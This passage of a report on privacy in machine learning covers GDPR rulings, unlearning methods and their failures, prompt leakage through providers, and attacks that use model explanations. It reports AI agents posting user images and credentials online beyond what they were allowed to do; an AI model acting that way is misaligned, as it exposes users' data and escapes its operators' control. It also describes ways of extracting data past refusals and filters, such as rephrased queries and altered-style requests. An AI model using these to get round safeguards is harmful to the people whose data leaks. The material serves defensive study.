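Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, took a different approach. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) points out that encoded information can still relate to a person. The board therefore asks whether anyone could get the information out, rather than what form it takes inside the model. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, that someone could

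- extract their personal data directly from the model, or
- obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost and the available technology. They also have to consider people who gain access to the model without permission. A model with a low average leak rate may therefore still not be anonymous, for example if it would readily reveal the home addresses of ten people out of 100 million.

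The board left the decision about each model to national regulators. The GDPR doesn't apply to the use of a model if the model is anonymous and its use involves no personal data. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase that data. When erasing only part of the dataset is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to delete all of it, or even the model, if this is proportionate.

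Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) also reject the Hamburg view in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that the GDPR still applies after training if a model has memorised data about identifiable people. Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) held a public consultation on the subject in 2025 (*Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*).

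In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for a US think tank, Kristian Stout (2026) argues that the law should focus on what models output. Stout notes that recent models reproduce only about 1–4% of the passages in standard tests, and that American law generally punishes disclosing or misusing information, rather than its presence in a model. But those tests mostly use ordinary text, and an average can't show whether a particular person's details are safe, which is what the EDPB wants to know.

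### The Munich rulings on song lyrics

Copyright law raises a similar question about whether a model contains a copy of a work. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that it can. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court decided that lyrics are reproduced both when a model memorises them and when it gives them to users, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model.

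The Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany (Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). An output filter might stop the model from reproducing the lyrics but would leave them in its weights. The judges accepted that removing training data from a model is difficult, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement (Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

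The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. It could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In July 2026, the Munich regional court also ruled for GEMA against the AI music company Suno and held it liable for damages (Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains a copy of the picture or song, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. A British court decided in 2025 that AI models are not infringing copies, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Whether a model's weights count as an unlawful copy may therefore depend on the country.

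### Retraining as the standard

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. If D is the training set and F is the data to forget, the goal is

unlearned model ≈ model trained from scratch on D without F

Retraining a model from scratch without the data to be forgotten removes that data's influence by definition, but can cost millions of dollars for a large model. It removes only what the model learned from that data. If a person asks a developer to forget one web page about them, the retrained model may still contain everything on it, learned from other pages. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore distinguishes between removing the influence of particular texts and removing a whole concept. A request for erasure may call for either.

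### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

The simplest substitute for retraining runs ordinary training in reverse. Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the loss on the forgotten data goes up instead of down:

maximise: average of −log p(text) over the texts in F

This loss has no upper limit. When the probability of a token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and the program continues to increase it. This can easily ruin the rest of the model, so developers often add a second term to the objective that rewards the model for keeping its behaviour on a sample of other data.

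Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which researchers introduced in 2024, pushes less hard as it succeeds:

minimise: (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability the original model assigned to a text, and p_new is the probability the changed model assigns to it. The developer chooses β, which controls how quickly the push fades. With β at 1, NPO starts by pushing as hard as gradient ascent, then pushes 18% as hard once the text is 10 times less probable and 2% as hard once it is 100 times less probable.

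Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and instead add instructions or examples to the prompt, or use a second model to steer the output away from the data meant to be forgotten. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that these methods remove nothing, since anyone who has the original weights can use the model without the added prompt or second model.

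### The TOFU benchmark

Researchers can't easily test unlearning on real people, because they rarely know everything a model's training data contains about a person. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A tester trains a model on all 4,000 answers, makes it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compares it with a reference model trained only on the remaining authors.

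The comparison uses the probabilities each model gives to correct and incorrect answers about the forgotten authors. A statistical test gives a p-value, called forget quality. A low value means the two models behave differently, and a value above 0.1 counts as a pass. A separate score, called utility, measures what the model can still do.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report these results for a Llama 3 model:

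| Method | Utility | Forget quality | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.62 | below 0.001 | No |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.001 | No |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.03 | No |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.26 | Yes |

Gradient ascent ruined the model and still failed the forgetting test, because the result didn't behave like a model that was never trained on data about the authors to be forgotten. Lizzo and Heck's method, UNLEARN, looks for the part of the weights tied to the unwanted data and removes it.

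The results depend heavily on the model and settings. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), NPO reached a forget quality of 0.94 and a utility of 0.49 when used to make a smaller Llama model forget 10% of the authors. Even a high forget quality means only that the test found no clear difference from the reference model. Differences are harder to detect with few questions, and the 1% version of TOFU has only 40.

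### Recovering "forgotten" postcodes

Hu and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes private details or just hides them. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained a language model to memorise these details, used five unlearning methods on some of them, and then tried to get those back.

One method combined gradient ascent with a term that protected the model's other behaviour. When asked for a postcode it was meant to have forgotten, the model usually produced nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by examining the probabilities the model gave to each possible character, because gradient ascent had made the correct characters so improbable that they stood out.

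Luck can't explain this result, because there are about 17.6 million possible codes with the same pattern of letters and digits. The researchers also found hidden information after using other methods, but the 97% figure applies only to this one. They call their recovery technique simple and far from optimal, so a more determined attacker might do better.

The experiment gave the attacker full access to the model, which a chatbot's users don't have. The model had also learned the invented details in a short burst of extra training, while a real model may have learned an address from many pages during its original training. Hu and colleagues also found that a recovery method known to work on general facts hardly worked on the private details they tested, so an attack that succeeds on one kind of data may fail on another.

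### Asking again in a different way

An attacker may not need the model's weights to recover forgotten data. Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, used four methods, one at a time, to make a Llama model forget two of TOFU's authors. They then had another AI model ask about the authors in various ways and rephrase its questions when they didn't work. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

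Before unlearning, 87.5% of replies leaked something. Afterwards, between 72.8% and 84.3% still did, depending on the method, so unlearning had achieved very little against this kind of questioning. Yet three of the four methods had scored above 0.9 for forget quality on the same authors.

These figures measure the share of replies that leaked information, not the share of facts recovered. Some of the leaks may also have been guesses. In the paper's main example, the model's reply correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from the surname. The 87.5% comes from a model trained on information about the authors, so it doesn't show how often a model could answer correctly by guessing.

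The researchers also checked ten replies by hand. The automatic grading was right for seven, counted two wrong answers as leaks, and missed one real leak. Ten replies are too few to correct the overall figures, but they suggest the true rate could differ noticeably. Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate recovery, since a damaged model may pick the right option even if it can't use the knowledge behind it.

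### Other languages and indirect questions

Unlearning in one language may not carry over to another. Lizzo and Heck made a Llama 3 model forget fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark in English. The model passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi's own script. When they removed the data in Hindi instead, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. They explain this with evidence that a model stores a fact partly in weights shared by all languages and partly in weights specific to each language.

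Gupta and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they translated their questions into seven languages, without the persistent rephrasing. Only 2.95% of replies leaked, with rates of 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can fail Lizzo and Heck's test without stating the forgotten fact, just by giving the answers different probabilities than the reference model does. Gupta's team counted the words a reply shared with the correct answer. If that answer was in English, the count could miss a correct reply in another script.

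Indirect questions can also reveal forgotten facts. A model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent his country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models with direct questions and six kinds of multi-step question. They measured

share forgotten = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the share forgotten is 75%. These are some of the results for a Llama model with eight billion weights, in per cent:

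| Method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Reasoning back from a false consequence | Ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted data and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. A tester who asked only direct questions would conclude that NPO had removed most of the knowledge, but the model could still use much of it in other kinds of reasoning. Indirect questions didn't always reveal more leaks, though. Two methods outside this table made the model forget roughly a fifth of the answers to direct questions and over 70% of the answers to questions that involved ruling out alternatives. Some multi-step questions are also easier to guess, which would make forgetting look less complete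 than it was.

### Damage to related knowledge

A method that removes its target may also harm similar knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to different texts. They tested RMU, a widely used method, for removing hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a Llama model. Sensitivity changed by 7.1% for the hazardous texts, by 6.0% for harmless texts on the same subjects, and by only 0.2% for general text. A benchmark of general knowledge could easily miss damage to such closely related knowledge.

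Three other methods changed the model's sensitivity to the hazardous texts by less than 0.1%. A change this small is a reason to check whether the method had any effect, though a large change wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Rolling back with saved checkpoints

Researchers at the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems are more optimistic about unlearning. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training in case the hardware fails. Brachfeld (2026), in *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*, describes how it works:

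1. Find a checkpoint from before the model encountered the unwanted data.
2. Train that checkpoint briefly on the data and record how each weight changes.
3. Subtract those changes from the finished model.

If a weight rises from 0.50 in the checkpoint to 0.53 after the brief training, the method subtracts that 0.03 increase from the same weight in the finished model, lowering it from, say, 0.80 to 0.77. The clean checkpoint probably helps because a model that has already memorised a text changes little when trained on it again, which leaves little to subtract.

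The team found that the method consistently removed the targeted information on standard benchmarks while preserving the model's reasoning. It worked even with checkpoints from very early in training, so a developer wouldn't have to save them often. But the university's announcement gives no figures and doesn't mention any attempt to recover the data with the methods that exposed the postcodes. Outsiders can't use the technique on most models, because companies rarely publish their checkpoints.

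### Refusals and output filters

Developers can also leave the data in the weights and try to keep it out of the replies. In refusal training, they show a chatbot examples of requests it should decline, such as a request for a private person's address, and reward it for declining similar ones. This makes a refusal more likely but doesn't erase the address. When researchers extracted books from commercial chatbots, as described earlier, refusals stopped only some of the attempts. A chatbot that refuses too readily will also decline reasonable requests, such as one for a clinic's phone number.

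An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text before the user sees it. One common design keeps an index of protected text and looks for long matches. If the next token would complete a match, the system picks a different token or stops the reply. The filter checks only the output, so it can catch an exact copy however the user asked for it.

A filter that blocks exact matches can miss altered copies. Suppose it blocks any run of 50 tokens that matches its index, and a model reproduces a 480-token passage with every 40th token changed. The copy is 97.5% identical to the original, but its longest matching run is only 39 tokens, so it passes. A filter that blocked much shorter runs would catch this copy, but would also interrupt ordinary replies that contain stock phrases.

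In 2023, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training text, but the model still leaked close variants. Asking for the text in a slightly different style was enough to get around the filter, and sometimes the model made small changes without being asked. The more recent study of *The Da Vinci Code* described earlier suggests how much such a filter could miss. About 50% more of the book was extractable when a few tokens per passage could differ.

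Filters for personal data look for phone numbers or addresses instead of long matches. They can miss details for the same reasons that developers' detectors miss them in training data. A filter that blocks a particular person's number also has to store that number in some form, which is a problem if the person has asked for it to be deleted. If a chatbot always stops just before a certain number, an attacker may conclude that the number is real.

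### Choosing a defence

The right defence depends mainly on who might get the data out, and on whether they have the weights.

| Threat | Suitable defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A user receives copied text by accident | Output filter and refusal training | Altered copies get through |
| Someone tries to extract data from an online chatbot | Unlearning, together with filters and limits on use | Rephrased and indirect questions may still work |
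| Someone has the model's weights | Keeping the data out of training, or retraining without it | Detectors miss some data, and retraining is expensive |
| A regulator orders the data's removal from the model | Retraining, or deleting the model | High cost, and other people may have copies |

Differential privacy also protects against someone who has the weights, within the limits of its guarantee, but a developer has to use it during training.

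The EDPB accepts output filters as one way to reduce the risk to people whose data a model has learned. It also suggests letting people report leaks of their data, so that the developer can reproduce them and try unlearning. But a regulator judging whether a model is anonymous should also consider what someone could extract with direct access to it, which a filter on the chatbot's website does not limit.

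This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can run them without the developer's filter and train them further to weaken their refusals. Ataee and Triantafillou cite studies in which more training on harmless data, or even a single training step, brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge. Developers of open models therefore have to deal with sensitive data before release. They can publish a corrected version later, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

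If a model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects other companies that build products on it to check whether its developer obtained that data lawfully. For example, they could find out whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer.

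## How do deployed systems leak data that the model was never trained on?

Context leakage is the disclosure of data that a model received while in use. Unlearning and retraining can't prevent it. When someone gives a chatbot a document, copies may end up in several places outside the model's weights.

Suppose a personnel manager pastes a confidential redundancy plan into the company's AI assistant and asks for a summary. The plan names 40 employees who will lose their jobs in March and mentions that one of them is on medical leave.

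### The prompt and who can read it

The company runs the assistant, but the model behind it usually runs on another firm's servers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that chatting with a model almost never changes its weights. Instead, the application sends the relevant part of the conversation, or a summary of it, with every new message. If the manager asks five follow-up questions, the application may send the plan to the other firm six times.

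The plan may also pass through firms the manager has never heard of. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer many models through one connection and forward each request to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. Every company that handles the request can see the whole prompt and reply, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

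*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos to find out who reads prompts on their way to AI services. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake credentials, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from there. These secrets work like the canaries planted in training data, but they expose leaks in the delivery of prompts rather than in the model's weights.

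Attackers had broken into at least three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest breach, the attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. A better-behaved model would not have prevented the theft. There may have been more breaches, because the method used to find these ones only detects thieves who use the secrets in a stolen prompt.

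Some sellers on a marketplace for AI models collected prompts without breaking into any system. They offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and kept what customers sent. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

The manager can reduce the damage by leaving out whatever the model doesn't need. A program inside the company could replace the names with "Employee 1" to "Employee 40", then restore them in the model's summary. A thief would learn about the job cuts but not who was losing their job. But redaction programs miss some details, as they do with training data.

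The company can also choose its providers directly instead of going through resellers, or run an open model on its own computers. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams, running a model locally makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

Some providers offer a confidential mode, which uses special hardware to shield data from other software on the server. However, NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that an intruder on one of its servers could have observed requests as the server processed them, including some in confidential mode.

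### Logs and retention limits

Applications and providers often keep copies of prompts, for example to investigate faults. How much an intruder can take depends on how long they keep them:

prompts exposed = prompts per day × (days kept + days the intruder stays)

If staff send 1,000 prompts a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, someone who copies the logs once gets 30,000 prompts. Even if the provider keeps no logs, an intruder who watches the traffic for 60 days gets 60,000. A retention limit therefore protects prompts that were deleted before a breach, such as last month's redundancy plan, but not prompts that an intruder reads as staff send them.

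With zero data retention, the strictest limit, a provider does not routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. Some of the requests stolen in the Dragos experiment were sent with this setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Some providers also seem to have ignored the setting. The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. In one case, someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

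The Chinese AI company MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them and opened some of them. It has switched this off on the routes where it confirmed the problem, and says it found no sign that other content had reached outsiders. The aggregator OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Each endpoint connects customers to one model at one provider. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

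Stored chats can also leak without any attacker. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible cloud storage (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats*, 2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses, and documents that people had apparently uploaded for private analysis. They also included customer-support chats from a manufacturer of sex dolls, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

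302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it, and they found no evidence that criminals had downloaded any. The app Chat & Ask AI exposed even more data. A researcher told 404 Media that a badly configured database had given him access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users (*Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*).

These were ordinary failures of storage and access. Companies left databases open long before chatbots existed, and the same precautions apply: keeping storage private by default, limiting who can open it, and deleting data nobody needs.

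A leak at a supplier can expose a company's data despite the company's own precautions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, describes how a breach at an inference provider exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a workplace app. A company that uses such an assistant therefore has to ask how long the assistant and its suppliers keep prompts.

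### Memory

The assistant may also save a note, such as "The accounts team closes in March". The note goes into ordinary storage outside the model, and the application adds it to a future prompt when it seems relevant. Loomba and Leong therefore compare an assistant's memory of someone to rereading notes.

If the whole company shares one memory, an accountant who asks about next year's staffing could receive the manager's note. To prevent this, the application can store each note under the user who created it and search only the notes of the user who is asking. Even then, if the manager later asks for a friendly welcome email to a new accountant, the assistant might mention the closure in it. Keeping a separate memory for each project, or turning memory off for confidential work, would reduce this risk.

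Notes can also be wrong. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. An assistant could similarly record, wrongly, that the personnel manager is on medical leave. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections.

An administrator can at least find a wrong note and edit or delete it. But they have to look for every copy, because deleting the original document may leave a summary of it in memory.

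### Retrieval for another user

Many company assistants search internal files before answering. The software turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A common measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a is the question's embedding and b is the passage's. The result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on who is asking.

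Suppose the manager has saved the plan on the company's network, and an accountant asks, "What is happening to my team in March?" The assistant normally gives the model the two best matches:

| Passage | Similarity | Can the accountant open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy plan | 0.91 | No |
| Team calendar | 0.74 | Yes |
| Holiday policy | 0.52 | Yes |

Without an access check, the model receives the plan and the calendar, and may reveal the job cuts in a truthful, helpful answer. If the software first removes everything the accountant can't open, the model receives the calendar and the holiday policy and has nothing confidential to reveal.

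A check before retrieval is a stronger defence than telling the model to keep the plan secret, because a model that already has the text must make the right decision every time. The earlier check also doesn't depend on wording, whereas a check on the finished answer may miss a paraphrase.

The check works only if the company has set its access rights correctly. If someone has accidentally shared the personnel folder with all staff, the accountant passes the check. The folder may have been open for years without anyone noticing, but the assistant can now find the relevant page in seconds. When the company changes access rights, it also has to update the search index, or the assistant will keep applying the old ones.

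### What an agent sends out

An assistant that works as an agent can send data to email accounts, websites and other programs. If the manager asks it to compare the redundancy payments with local practice, it might paste part of the plan into a web search. Hostile text in a document can also trick an assistant into disclosing information.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had posted links to 53 images from ChatGPT users on other websites without the company's knowledge (CNA, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error*, 2026). The company declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*). Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training and expected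 its review to take months.

Unlike the 302.ai exposure, this leak involved something the agents did. They could post the links only because they had access to both the images and outside websites. A company can limit this risk with rules outside the model. It can give the agent only the files a task needs, restrict where it may send data, and require a person's approval before anything leaves the company.

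A list of approved websites isn't always enough to prevent leaks. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Many programmers need their agents to use code-hosting sites, so the rule also has to distinguish private repositories from public ones.

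The inference provider Together AI had kept samples of customers' prompts from June and July for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents then published a credential that unlocked the samples, and that an intruder downloaded them. This leak depended on both the agent's mistake and the company's decision to keep the prompts.

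### Contextual integrity

Access rights can't prevent every leak. The personnel manager is entitled to read the whole plan, including the note about medical leave. If the manager asks an agent to tell a team leader which posts will close, the agent is allowed to open the plan and write to the team leader, but it should not mention the medical leave.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, explains why. Under this theory, a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which may be appropriate to give to a doctor but not to a bank's loan officer, even though it is equally sensitive in both cases.

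Contextual integrity describes a disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared (*PrivacyFlow*, 2026). When an employee tells the personnel department about an illness to arrange sick pay, the terms are that the department will use the information for that purpose. Sending it to a team leader changes the recipient and breaks those terms.

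*CI-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents follow such norms at work. Each scenario normally contains four pieces of information that the agent needs to pass on and four sensitive ones that it should withhold, with 1,000 pieces across all scenarios. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

An agent could avoid all violations by sending nothing, so the benchmark also measures how much of the necessary information it shares. Violations tended to increase with the amount of necessary information shared (correlation 0.39). That would account for only about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared), which suggests that an agent can commit fewer violations without an equal loss of usefulness. GPT-5.2 both generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the test partly reflects how a language model interprets office norms.

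The models with the highest and lowest rates date from 2025, but newer ones still make such mistakes. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra broke contextual integrity when a personnel worker asked it to send an update about a job candidate using Gmail and Google Docs. This single demonstration doesn't show how often the model does this.

AgentDAM, a benchmark for web agents, counts any use of a task's sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. This is a good test of whether an agent uses more data than it needs, but it doesn't distinguish between telling the doctor and telling the loan officer. Asking a model whether a disclosure would be appropriate isn't enough either, because its judgement may differ from its behaviour. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites research on this gap.

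### When chats become training data

Context can become training data if a developer trains its next model on stored chats. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that the developers of most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. If the personnel manager had pasted the plan into a personal chatbot account, the developer might later have trained on it, and the new model could have memorised parts of it.

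The controls described above would then no longer protect those parts. Every user of the new model would share the same weights, so separate memories and access checks couldn't keep the plan from the accountant. Deleting the chat would remove the stored copy but not what the model had learned.

Users can often opt out of training, but a provider that doesn't train on chats may still store them. On OpenRouter, for example, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on customers' data, but customers have to change separate settings to exclude those that only store it.

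## Do explanation and confidentiality conflict?

When a lender explains why its model refused someone a loan, it discloses something about how the model works. The explanation also describes the applicant, and it may reveal information about earlier customers whose records were used to train the model. Researchers have built attacks that target all three kinds of information, though an attack that succeeds on one dataset often fails on another.

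### Attributions and training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used feature attributions to guess whether a record was in a model's training data. As a network trains, it usually becomes more certain about its training records, so a small change to one of them hardly affects the output and the slopes in a gradient explanation are small. The slopes are larger for records about which the network is undecided, and more of those come from outside the training data. The attacker measures how much the attributions φ vary within one explanation:

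spread = Σ (φᵢ − average φ)²

Attributions of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 have a spread of 0.02, while 1, −1 and 0 have a spread of 2. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the spread of its attributions is below a threshold. They can set this threshold by training their own model on similar data.

The researchers ran 100 attacks on each of several datasets. Half the records tested were from the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack worked on shopping histories with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on images and did no better than guessing on census records and a smaller set of hospital data, which had far fewer features.

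Overfitting explains much of the difference. The network for the Texas data was right about 98% of its training records and 52% of other records, while the census network scored 85% on both. Reducing overfitting can therefore make this attack harder without making the explanations worse. The explanations also gave no detectable help to an attacker who already knew the model's loss on a record, so they matter most when a service returns little else.

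Attacks on LIME explanations did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because LIME relies on altered copies that don't resemble real records, which also lets a dishonest developer fool it. But they tested LIME only on small models, and in that test the gradient attack failed on the shopping data too.

### Explanations that show training records

Some explanations show users the training records that most influenced a decision. A training record usually strongly influences the model's output for that same record, so an attacker can submit a record and check whether the explanation includes it. When each explanation contained five records, this attack exposed 21% of the training records in the census data, 24% in a set of dog and fish photos, and 63% in the hospital data. It produces no false positives, because every record shown comes from the training data.

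Unusual people were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and the attack exposed every one of them in the training set. But it exposed Black people in the census data less often than average, so belonging to a small group doesn't always increase the risk.

The researchers also tried to recover records they didn't already have, by repeatedly submitting new inputs chosen so that the records already recovered would have no influence. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photo records, but only 4 to 5% of the 2,000 records in each of the other two datasets, which had far fewer features. These were simple models with small training sets, but this kind of explanation exposes other people's data even without a clever attack, because it consists of that data. OLMoTrace can show users training documents because they were already public, but a hospital can't show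 users its patients' records.

### Counterfactuals and membership

A counterfactual explanation shows how far the applicant was from a different decision, though it doesn't show anyone else's record. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so a long distance suggests that the applicant's record was used in training. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack that uses this distance and needs only the record and one counterfactual. In the stronger version, the attacker trains comparison models on other data and checks whether the distance is unusual for a record the model wasn't trained on.

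The tests covered three ways of finding counterfactuals. The attack worked best on data about home-equity loans, where it identified 5.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Guessing would have identified 1%. On census and diabetes data, the attack performed about as well as guessing.

In the most successful case, the training records had shorter distances, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers attribute this to the method's use of a second model to generate counterfactuals, because that model's outputs tend to resemble its training data. An attacker would have to know whether shorter or longer distances indicate training records.

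A 5.1% detection rate helps an attacker more when a larger share of the people they suspect were in the training data. If half the people on the attacker's list were in the data, about 84% of the flags would be correct. If only one in 100 were, about 5% of the flags would be correct.

### Reading the applicant's data from an explanation

The applicant may have more to lose than the people in the training data. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of income, whatever the applicant's debt, and the average income is £30,000. With income in thousands of pounds, the SHAP value is

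φ = 0.01 × (income − 30)

A value of +0.10 means an income of £40,000. Anyone who intercepts the explanation and knows the formula can work that out.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, describes a proof that an attacker can recover inputs from exact Shapley values for linear regression in general. With a more complex model, an attacker can submit made-up inputs, learn how inputs relate to explanations, and use this to estimate the inputs behind someone else's explanation. One team demonstrated the method on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Another team inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model didn't use those features, because other inputs were correlated with them.

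None of this requires the applicant's record to be in the training data, so defences against memorisation don't help. A lender should store and share an explanation as carefully as the application.

### Copying a model from its explanations

A company may also worry that competitors will use its explanations to copy its model. In a linear model,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

the slope for each input is its weight, so a single gradient explanation reveals every weight. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this idea to neural networks. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, their copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels, as Oksuz and colleagues report. A gradient contains a number for every pixel, whereas a label is one of ten digits,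 so each query gives away far more.

Counterfactuals can be just as revealing. If a model's decision boundary is a straight line and the counterfactual is the nearest point on it, one explanation is enough to draw the whole boundary, because the boundary passes through that point at a right angle to the line connecting it to the applicant. A lender whose method changes as few inputs as possible gives away less, because the counterfactual need not be the nearest point by straight-line distance. For a neural network trained on census data, about 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original in roughly 93% of cases. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed for a complete copy is still unknown for many kinds of model.

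But an attack that uses explanations to copy a model may succeed without their help. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues that used LIME and SHAP to choose its next queries. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, choosing inputs by their importance scores was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

LIME did help attackers in another way, by revealing the ranges into which it usually sorts numbers such as income. Knowing these ranges made copies up to 41 percentage points more accurate. But by default, LIME divides the ranges at the quartiles of a data sample, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. The researchers built an attack that did this without using explanations. On models with continuous inputs, its copies agreed with the original 7 percentage points more often than those from the earlier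 attack, which had LIME's ranges.

Hiding LIME's ranges would therefore have protected these models very little. The result applies to tabular data and to attackers who have similar data and know the type of model they are copying. It doesn't show that gradients are safe to publish.

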